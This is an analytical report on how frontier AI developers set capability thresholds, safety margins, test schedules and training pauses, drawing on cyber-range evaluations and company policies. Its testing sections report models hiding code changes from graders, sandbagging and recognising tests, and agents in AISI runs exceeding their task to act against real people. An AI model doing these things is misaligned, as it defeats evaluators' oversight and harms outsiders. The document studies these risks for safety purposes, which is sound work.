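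A developer that stops training as soon as the alarm sounds can leave S, the time needed to build safeguards, out of its safety margin, because the model will not improve while its engineers work. With tests every four months, it could set its alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level instead of an eighth. This suggests setting two limits. At an eighth, the developer starts building safeguards and keeps training. At a quarter, it stops training unless the safeguards are finished. The pause is then needed only if the work runs late or the model improves faster than forecast.

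The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In the example with tests every four months, eight months can pass between a test where the model scores just below the alarm level and the completion of the safeguards. The developer has allowed for two doublings in that time. If ability doubles every two months instead, there will be four, and the model will end up at four times the dangerous level. Planning for the faster rate means setting the first alarm at one thirty-second of the dangerous level. But if the slower rate is right, that alarm will sound eight months earlier than necessary. It therefore makes sense for the early alarm to trigger less disruptive steps, such as planning and more thorough tests, and for the pause to begin only at the higher limit.

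Steady doubling is also an assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says its analysis is limited by the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. According to the Romanian article *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, the company also told investors in November that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened. A wider margin helps if growth is somewhat faster than expected, but it doesn't help much if an ability goes from almost nothing to dangerous between two tests.

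### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which meant succeeding at half of a list of tasks. The policy explicitly allowed for weak elicitation by counting abilities that appeared only after further training and prompting that cost up to 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic committed to pausing training before a model's abilities exceeded the containment measures in place.

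The policy called for tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the alarm and the danger. A model just below the alarm at one test could therefore use four times as much effective compute by the next, leaving a margin of only a factor of 1.5. Two months into a run at constant speed, another month of training would use up that margin.

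After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

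The October 2024 revision kept the fourfold rule but extended the calendar interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The revision also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. Each change is reasonable alone, but together they are awkward, because a longer interval needs a larger margin and Anthropic dropped its numerical margin. With a four-month doubling time, the alarm threshold has to be about 40% lower when tests are six months apart than when they are three months apart.

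Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the policy's basic promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

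The text in force from July 2026 commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is also when a company would lose the most by stopping.

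Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one did not produce the clear evidence that might have persuaded other companies and governments to act. Governments had been slow to act on safety, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

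The argument about competitors best supports dropping the promise to pause. Ambiguity by itself is a reason for a wider margin, and Anthropic had dealt with it by adding safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The difficulty of meeting the highest security standards is a stronger reason to drop the promise, but the promise was meant to cover the case in which a developer could not build the protections in time.

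Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder. Holden Karnofsky, who had done much to promote if-then commitments, advocated for the change. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, now considers specific commitments a mistaken strategy and prefers aspirational goals.

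In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because it relies on "strong arguments" for safety and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. He also cites a critic, writing as aysja, who objects that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, that is a reason against letting companies govern themselves. The objection is serious for any capability-triggered pause, since the ambiguity Anthropic describes would also affect a regulator's tests.

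In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. It used that freedom for its November 2026 delays. Nobody outside the company can count on a voluntary pause, though it may protect people just as well as a promised one.

### A threshold that a forecast can cross

The rewritten policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers it crossed if it sees, or expects to see, AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. Double the rate means two years' worth of progress in one year. If a normal year multiplied effective compute by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

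The threshold has something like a safety margin built in, because an expectation is enough to trigger it. Anthropic can act on its forecast without waiting for a model to pass a test. But it is hard to say when such a threshold has been crossed, and the company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July revision, AI progress has to speed up overall, so the threshold does not apply if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

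According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic warned within months that it might be approaching the threshold, in a stock-market filing dated 2 November. In the 10 November version, it said that the threshold should be treated as reached. Playtech attributes the change to a reassessment of what future models might do, not necessarily to a new technical discovery. The margin calculation supports this kind of early response, but outsiders can't check it by rerunning a test.

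### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Most developers describe their thresholds in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only two, those of xAI and Magic, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. A number is easier to check than a description, but it becomes outdated sooner as models and tests change.

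OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. *High* means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops such a model, and robust safeguards before it deploys the model. *Critical* means that a model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards while it develops such a model, even if it doesn't plan to release it. The second version of the framework, from April 2025, adds that OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be sufficient.

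This makes Critical the level that matters for a training pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI applied that level to Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached it. Because the requirement for safeguards begins only at Critical, OpenAI will have to stop training to build them unless it starts work well before a model reaches that level.

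Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses timing more directly. Its *critical capability levels* are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took protective measures. For each level, the company runs early-warning tests with an *alert threshold*, a score indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This threshold accounts for G, the formula's term for growth between tests. To also allow time to build safeguards, the company would need to lower the threshold or pause training once a model crosses it.

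### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to writing this procedure into law. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing the models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR quotes, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also set a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and doubts about how well the safeguards work. These match the parts of the calculation above quite closely, but the code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

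Under Measures 1.1 and 1.2 of the code, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and their published framework must describe and justify the choice of trigger points. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier that their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but they must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The code does not require them to forecast a model's score on a particular test. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with development only if it finds the risks acceptable.

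California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The duty to comply gives a company's own rules some legal force, but the company chooses those rules and can revise them. The law calls for a review of risk assessments and safeguards when a company decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but sets no test dates during training.

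New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither state specifies a score at which a developer has to stop.

### When to test

Developers first scheduled tests mainly by increases in compute, but they chose different intervals. OpenAI's original framework, published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic chose a fourfold rise, and Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise.

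For pretraining, computation is a reasonable guide to when to test. Forecasts already use it, the developer can schedule tests in advance, and buying more processors brings the next test forward, so the model doesn't improve more than planned between tests. But if each test comes at a fixed multiple of the computation used by the previous one, the gaps late in training are long. In a four-month run at constant speed, testing at every fourfold increase, counting back from the end, would put tests at about two days, one week, one month and four months, with none during the last three months of training. Testing at every doubling would still leave a gap of two months.

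Test scores can also change a lot when computation increases fourfold. If Chinchilla's developers had used four times as much computation, split equally between model size and data, the loss would have been 1.89 instead of 1.94, according to Hoffmann's formula. On the invented hacking test from the discussion of forecasts, the score would rise from about 18% to about 60%. An alarm set at 20% would not sound at the first test, and by the next test the score would be three times the limit.

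**Calendar time** is easy for outsiders to check. Testing at fixed intervals also catches improvements from better prompts and tools, which can happen without further training. However, a fixed interval becomes less safe as progress speeds up. Ability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months, but if it doubles every two months, it grows eightfold. Anthropic's experience with three-month tests shows that shortening the interval leaves less time to improve the tests when the same people also have to run them.

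The developer could instead schedule a test whenever the model's loss falls by a set amount, such as 0.01. The developer already measures loss during pretraining, and loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, so there is no need to estimate effective compute. This schedule would have worked very poorly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though, because it would have triggered hardly any tests in almost three years.

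Reinforcement learning (RL) causes a similar problem for schedules based on computation. Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of computation and RL adds 20. The total has risen by a factor of 1.2, and no test is due until it has risen by a factor of four, but the model may already have learned to operate a computer and work on a task for hours.

Effective compute can't easily fix this. To convert RL into an equivalent amount of pretraining, the developer needs to know how much ability each unit of RL adds. That depends on the tasks, the rewards and the starting model, and it changes as the run moves along its S-shaped curve. A unit of RL on hacking exercises may add far more dangerous ability than a unit on school mathematics. The developer would have to test the model to find out, but it needs the conversion to schedule those tests.

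Anthropic and METR both tried to avoid the problem with rules that require a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever comes first. Six months now looks too long for reinforcement learning. The EU code suggests a wider choice of trigger points, including development stages, the compute a model uses to answer, who has access to it, and what tools it has. These are useful because a model can become much more dangerous when its developer gives it a network connection, even if its weights haven't changed.

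For the four-month run above, a developer might schedule full tests a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and at the end, then again before the model enters any RL environment with internet access. During RL, it could run a short automatic test on every saved checkpoint and a full round every two weeks, or sooner if scores on the short test rise faster than forecast. Tests need to be closer together when the model is improving faster, so if early results exceed the forecast, the developer should shorten the interval, or lower the alarm threshold if it can't test more often.

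## Testing a model's capabilities during training

Testers measure what a partly trained model can do by taking a copy of a checkpoint, preparing it to work on tasks, giving it tools inside a sealed network and counting how often it succeeds. The developer then compares the score with its forecast and its alarm level. Tests in which the model tries to break into a server are a good example because they show most of what can go wrong.

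### From a saved checkpoint to a score

The developer first has to decide whether to pause training until the test results are in. If training continues, the tested version of the model will be days or weeks out of date by the time the developer gets the score.

A checkpoint from pretraining can't be tested as it is, because it has only learned to continue text. If testers ask it to find a way into a server, it may respond with a second request, as if continuing a list of exercises. Testers therefore first give it a short course of extra training on examples of following instructions and running commands. This is meant to make its existing ability usable, not to teach it hacking. Testers should use the same course for every checkpoint, or they won't know whether a higher score came from pretraining or from a better course. The score will probably still be too low, because the finished model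 will go through far more reinforcement learning (RL) than the checkpoint did. Developers also usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has missed this stage, so careful testers put it through a shortened version before testing it.

A checkpoint from RL already follows instructions and uses tools, so testers can start almost at once. However, it may also have learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse. An RL checkpoint may also have practised on exercises much like the test, in which case it will do better on the test than on an unfamiliar server. But RL scores the model on every exercise it attempts, so if those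 exercises include hacking, engineers can see a sudden improvement before anyone has scheduled a test.

Next, testers connect the copy to a *scaffold*, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, repeating this until the model finishes or uses up its token allowance. The computer and the target server are on an isolated network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the model works in a simulated environment with a standard set of security tools, and the software condenses the record of the model's work when it grows too long.

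A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same checkpoint may get into the server on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore run the task many times and rebuild the network before each attempt. A program checks whether the model has produced something only a successful intruder could have, such as a secret text stored on the server. A log shows how far each failed attempt got. People should also read some of the records, since an attempt can fail for a trivial reason, such as a missing program.

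The testers then repeat the tests with stronger elicitation. They fix trivial failures, raise the token limit, improve the tools, allow several attempts, and perhaps train the copy on similar tasks. If the model gets stuck early in a task, they can start it at a later step to see whether it can do the rest. If the second round gives about the same score as the first, the testers have some reason to think the score is close to the best the model can do, but if the score is much higher, they need a third round.

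### From single puzzles to a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, has published the most useful results of this kind. Its easier tests are *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. AISI sorts them into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

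A puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. Puzzles also leave out defenders who might notice the intrusion. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives these as reasons why AISI moved on to building cyber ranges, which have several operating systems and a realistic network layout.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the results published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

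Complete break-ins are a poor warning signal, for the reason given in the discussion of emergent abilities. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish only about 3% of its attempts, and testers who ran it ten times would most likely see no completions. They could tell from partial scores that it was getting close.

They also show where a model gets stuck. If the three finished attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6 completed. This suggests that the range has a hard stretch near the middle and that a model that gets past it will often reach the end. A developer that saw an average of 16 steps and assumed its model was only halfway to a working attack would underestimate how close the model was.

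AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, concerns industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. Without a record of the model's steps, the result would have looked like evidence of that weakness.

Both ranges were weakly defended. Over the following months AISI built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed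 run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault.

This is a clear example of a test result beating a recorded forecast, with some caveats. A set-up error placed the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the range had automatic protection but no security team responding to alarms, and that AISI had turned off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Even so, the set-up error can't explain why one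 model failed every time while the other two succeeded every time, because all three worked under broadly the same conditions.

The tests were quick and cheap compared with building the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A developer that runs its attempts in parallel can have a dozen results within a few days. Designing a range that the next model won't solve immediately takes much longer, so a developer has to start long before the training run in which it will be used.

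### Two checkpoints of one model

After the April results, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the new checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI pointed out that large improvements can come from later versions of the same model as well as from new model releases.

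Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the model became twice as good at hacking in a month. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, and this makes a real improvement more likely. The size of the improvement is still very uncertain.

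Neither result is a clear example of a test during training. AISI says its April test took place before deployment, but does not say whether training had ended. The newer checkpoint also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder, so it was at least ready for use. The two results do show that a test result applies to a particular checkpoint. A developer whose model stays below the alarm level in April can't assume the same of the version it is training in May, even if the model has kept its name and no test is due yet.

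Testing a series of checkpoints is more informative than testing only one because it shows how fast the score is rising. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, says that Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model and based its final judgement on the candidates for release and on the trend during training.

### How tests mislead

**Weak elicitation** makes a model look less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one case. When GPT-4 Turbo was first tested on one kind of software flaw, it exploited 5% of the examples. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

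The token allowance matters just as much. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared allowances of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per puzzle. With the larger allowance, the length of task that the best recent models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a human expert would take. No model finished The Last Ones with an allowance under 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions for Mythos Preview, which finished three out of ten attempts with 100 million.

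This greatly affects the safety margin. The example in the discussion of thresholds assumed that tests might understate ability by half, which put the alarm at 25% of the dangerous level with continuous testing. If a model has 14 hours of ability but a test measures only 2, the alarm should be set at about 7%. With four months between tests, it should be set at under 4%, so low that the developer would do better to pay for more tokens.

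Testers can often detect this error by plotting the score against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising when they stop, the score is only a minimum. AISI has found that each doubling of the allowance adds about the same number of percentage points, so the last few points on a hard test can be very expensive. It has also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that keeps the same allowance for years to make its results comparable will understate its newest model the most. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with an allowance of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

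Testing with too few runs can overstate or understate a model's success rate. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with anything from 26% to 88%. AISI acknowledges that its samples are large enough to show that more tokens help but too small to estimate success rates precisely. A string of failures can falsely reassure a developer hoping for a low score, since a model that gets into a quarter of servers will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, testers need 59 failures and no successes.

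At $168 a run, the total comes to about $10,000. Failed runs may cost more, since the model can use up its whole allowance, but the total is still trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which makes this the least excusable of the errors here.

**A saturated test** is too easy to distinguish between strong models. By May 2026, AISI's set of puzzles had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small token allowance. AISI could tell that the model had passed the top of its scale but not by how much. Saturation is easy to spot because scores are close to 100%, but it is harder to fix in time, as AISI's experience with Zero Energy shows.

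High scores can also come from memory. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had been trained on some of the material, so it built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39%. Some of the drop may be because the new problems were harder. But the result was still worrying, because Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test.

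**Cheating** usually raises the score. A model being tested on breaking into a server may instead find the answer in a file the testers left behind, or alter the program that checks its work. Anthropic has seen Claude do something similar in some training exercises, where it hid code changes from the automatic grader in order to pass. Anthropic then gave models the records of these sessions and asked for a summary of the work, without telling them about the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. This figure measures how often the model discloses cheating, not how often it cheats, and it comes from sessions where Anthropic already knew cheating had occurred.

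Asking the model whether it cheated is useful but not sufficient. It's better to compare the final score with the log of steps. If an attempt is scored as a success but the model never took the steps that lead to the secret, somebody should read the record. Cheating can also matter for safety, because a model that gets access to the grading program hasn't demonstrated the skill being tested but may have demonstrated another one.

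The remaining error comes from **models that recognise a test**. A model that realises it is being tested for hacking might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* examines evaluation awareness, Anthropic's term for the ability to recognise a test. The easiest sign to count is a remark in the model's written reasoning that the situation looks like a test. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. A model that recognises a test also won't necessarily sandbag.

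Other signs of sandbagging are less direct. A model may fail easy puzzles but solve harder ones of the same kind, or its score may rise sharply after a little extra training that couldn't have taught it much. Barnett and Thiergart think such training might defeat sandbagging on known types of vulnerability, where people can supply correct examples. They don't think it would work for attacks that humans haven't discovered, since there are no examples to train on.

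### Whether a low score can ever be reassuring

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can put a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A test in which a model breaks into a server proves that it can, but if the model fails, the testers have no principled way to tell whether better prompts or tools would have changed the result. A model can also learn while it works. One that is mediocre at each part of an attack might pick up what it lacks from material it finds along the way, so testing the parts separately may not show whether it can carry out the whole attack.

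The argument is weaker for misuse than for models acting on their own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting results from the model. In principle they can be, because they can have versions of the model that don't refuse requests and can train them further. They lose this advantage if the weights leak, and they may not match a government with a large budget and many specialists. If the danger is a model that pursues its own goals, even the best testers may miss abilities that the model might use.

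Barnett and Thiergart also criticize the idea of a safety margin, which works only if a model shows a milder ability that serves as a warning well before it shows the dangerous one. A single advance may produce both at once, in which case testing would give no warning, however frequent it was.

In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had solved AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The results don't contradict each other, since the targets were different and AISI's network had no human defenders. But anyone who had treated the September result as a ceiling would have prepared for a less capable model.

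A developer can make a sensible decision without proof of an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A high score is enough reason to stop, even if the test missed some of the model's abilities. After a low score, the developer has to judge how likely it is that the hidden ability is larger than the margin. Testers can inform that judgment by retesting old checkpoints with each new scaffold to see how far the original scores fell short. If the shortfall has never been more than threefold, a margin that allows for tenfold is reasonable, though it may not be enough.

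AISI is working on a related check, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Testers keep raising the token allowance until the model stops completing harder tasks. A low score is better evidence of low ability if scores have stayed flat as the allowance grew than if they are still rising. However, the check addresses only one explanation for failure, which is that the model had too few tokens. The model might still need better tools, or be sandbagging.

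Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this. They agree that demonstrated abilities set a minimum for security, and that test results can mark the latest point at which a developer has to act. But they reject treating tests as the main assurance of safety. The reply is persuasive for errors that change slowly, like those from weak scaffolds and small allowances, because past shortfalls help predict the next one. Sandbagging and abilities that arrive without warning are harder to predict this way, since a very large error may follow a long record of small ones. A developer can therefore rely on test results much more as a reason to stop training than as a reason to continue.

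### Testing with the safeguards lowered

A model that refuses to hack will score close to zero on a hacking test. That score is useful for assessing a product, but it doesn't measure what a thief could do with the weights after removing the refusals. To measure the model's full capability, testers have to lower the safeguards. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, and OpenAI's published Astra results come from a special form of access, not the default one.

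The test itself then becomes hazardous. Testers take a model that won't refuse, tell it to attack computers, and work hard to make it as good at this as possible. Often the main protection for everyone else is the network's isolation. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's mistakenly connected test environment both began in cybersecurity tests. AISI disclosed an incident of its own in August 2026. It had given agents internet access because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

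AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests while they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. It resumed most of the work around the end of September. The pause also had a downside for safety, because a developer that relies on an outside tester gets no new results while testing is paused. If training continues in the meantime, the gap between tests grows, and the margin must grow too.

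The obvious precaution is to disconnect the range from the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But this weakens elicitation, since the model can't look anything up or download tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The lack of a connection hardly mattered for the Astra models, which solved the range anyway. It matters more for a weaker checkpoint that fails but might have succeeded with internet access.

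Testers also need to know what the model can do before they can choose how strong the isolation should be, but they are running the test to find that out. If they build the isolation for the forecast ability, it will be weakest against a model that is much better than expected, which is the case the test exists to catch. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at its Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model might also find a flaw in the software that seals off a cyber range.

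Testers can reduce the problem by starting with the least hazardous tests. Written questions need no tools, and a single puzzle needs only one isolated machine. If a checkpoint does much better on these than forecast, the developer can strengthen the isolation and monitoring before testing the model in a full range. This takes longer, and it works less well once the strongest models get nearly everything right on the easy tests. The developer should then assume that the model is at least as capable as the best one anybody has tested, and build isolation for that level of capability before the first run.

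## Deciding whether a test result calls for a pause

When a test score comes in, the developer has to compare it with the forecast and with the level of ability that its existing safeguards can handle. The first comparison shows whether the result is surprising, and the second shows whether the model is dangerous. They are easy to confuse because an alarming score often exceeds both levels, but a score can exceed either one alone.

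| Score compared with the forecast | Ability compared with what the safeguards can handle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | Within | Continue as planned |
| Higher | Within | Continue, but make a new forecast and test earlier |
| As expected | Beyond | Pause until the late safeguards are finished |
| Higher | Beyond | Pause, make a new forecast and build stronger safeguards than planned |

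Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will break into a test server in 10% of attempts. Its safeguards are adequate for any model that succeeds less than 30% of the time, a limit that already includes a safety margin. If the model's true success rate turns out to be 20%, training can continue. But because the forecast was too low, the next test is probably scheduled too late, and the developer may need safeguards this year that it had planned for next year. It should make a new forecast and move up both the test and the safeguards.

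A developer that forecast a score of 40% and built safeguards for that level can also continue training when the model scores 40%, even though the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the forecast was right but the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to pause, but it knows what it has to finish. If the model exceeds both the forecast and the safeguards, the developer has more work to do, because it designed even its unfinished safeguards for a weaker model.

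A score far below the forecast needs an explanation too. The scaffold may have broken, or the model may be sandbagging.

### Whether the score really beats the forecast

Suppose the model attacks the server ten times and succeeds three times. If p is the forecast success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least k successes in n attempts is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

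If a model is forecast to succeed 10% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts is about 7%, so luck could explain that result. The chance of six or more is about 0.015%. After six successes, the testers should check that the model didn't cheat, and if it didn't, they should accept that the forecast was wrong.

The 7% is how often a model that matched the forecast would do this well, not the probability that the forecast was right. A developer that runs many tests should also expect some surprises. Even if every forecast is correct, twenty unrelated tests that each have a 7% chance of a surprise will produce at least one about 77% of the time.

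Testers can also estimate which true success rates could plausibly have produced three successes in ten. The Wilson method, a common approximation, gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 60%, which just excludes the forecast. The range of 7% to 65% in the discussion of testing comes from a more cautious method and includes the forecast. If the choice of method determines whether the range includes the forecast, the testers need more data. Both ranges also include success rates low enough for the safeguards to handle easily and rates well above what they can handle.

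Ninety more attempts would settle most of this. They would cost about $15,000 at $168 each, the price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. If the model succeeded in 30 of the 100 attempts, the Wilson range would narrow to 22% to 40%, and the chance of at least 30 successes with a true rate of 10% would be about one in 40 million. If it succeeded in 13, the range would be 8% to 21%, and the first three successes would probably have been luck. However, more attempts only reduce the effect of luck. The test will still underestimate the model if the scaffold is bad, and results from one server will still be poor evidence about other servers.

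These calculations use a single forecast success rate of 10%, but a sensible forecast covers a range. Suppose the developer considered success rates of 2%, 8% and 20% equally likely, which still gives an average of 10%. The chance of three or more successes is 12% instead of 7%, and the chance of six or more rises from 0.015% to about 0.2%. The same scores are weaker evidence against this forecast, because the developer had already allowed for a fairly capable model. That shouldn't reassure anyone, because a developer that gave a 20% success rate a one-in-three chance should have built safeguards for it before training began.

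### Whether a pause is worth its cost

The developer can rarely be certain that its model is beyond what the safeguards can handle. Let q be the probability that it is, H the average harm that a pause would prevent in that case, and C the cost of the delay. On this simple accounting, the developer should pause if

$$qH > C, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q > \frac{C}{H}$$

In an invented example, a month's pause costs $200 million. If the model is beyond the safeguards, another month of training carries a 2% chance of a theft or escape that does $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm, H, is $2 billion. The developer should pause if q, the probability that the model is beyond the safeguards, is above 10%. The $200 million pause would avoid $100 million of expected harm if q were 5%, and $600 million if it were 30%.

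The developer can therefore have good reason to stop a model that is probably safe. The test result matters because it changes q. Suppose that before the test the developer gave a 10% probability to a true success rate of 30%, which is too much for its safeguards, and a 90% probability to the forecast rate of 10%. A model with the higher rate gets three or more successes in ten attempts about 61.7% of the time, and a model with the lower rate does so about 7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, three or more successes raise the probability of danger to

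$$q = \frac{0.1 \times 0.617}{0.1 \times 0.617 + 0.9 \times 0.070} \approx 0.49$$

So a result that luck could explain is still enough to justify a pause. With fewer than three successes, q would fall to about 4% and training could continue.

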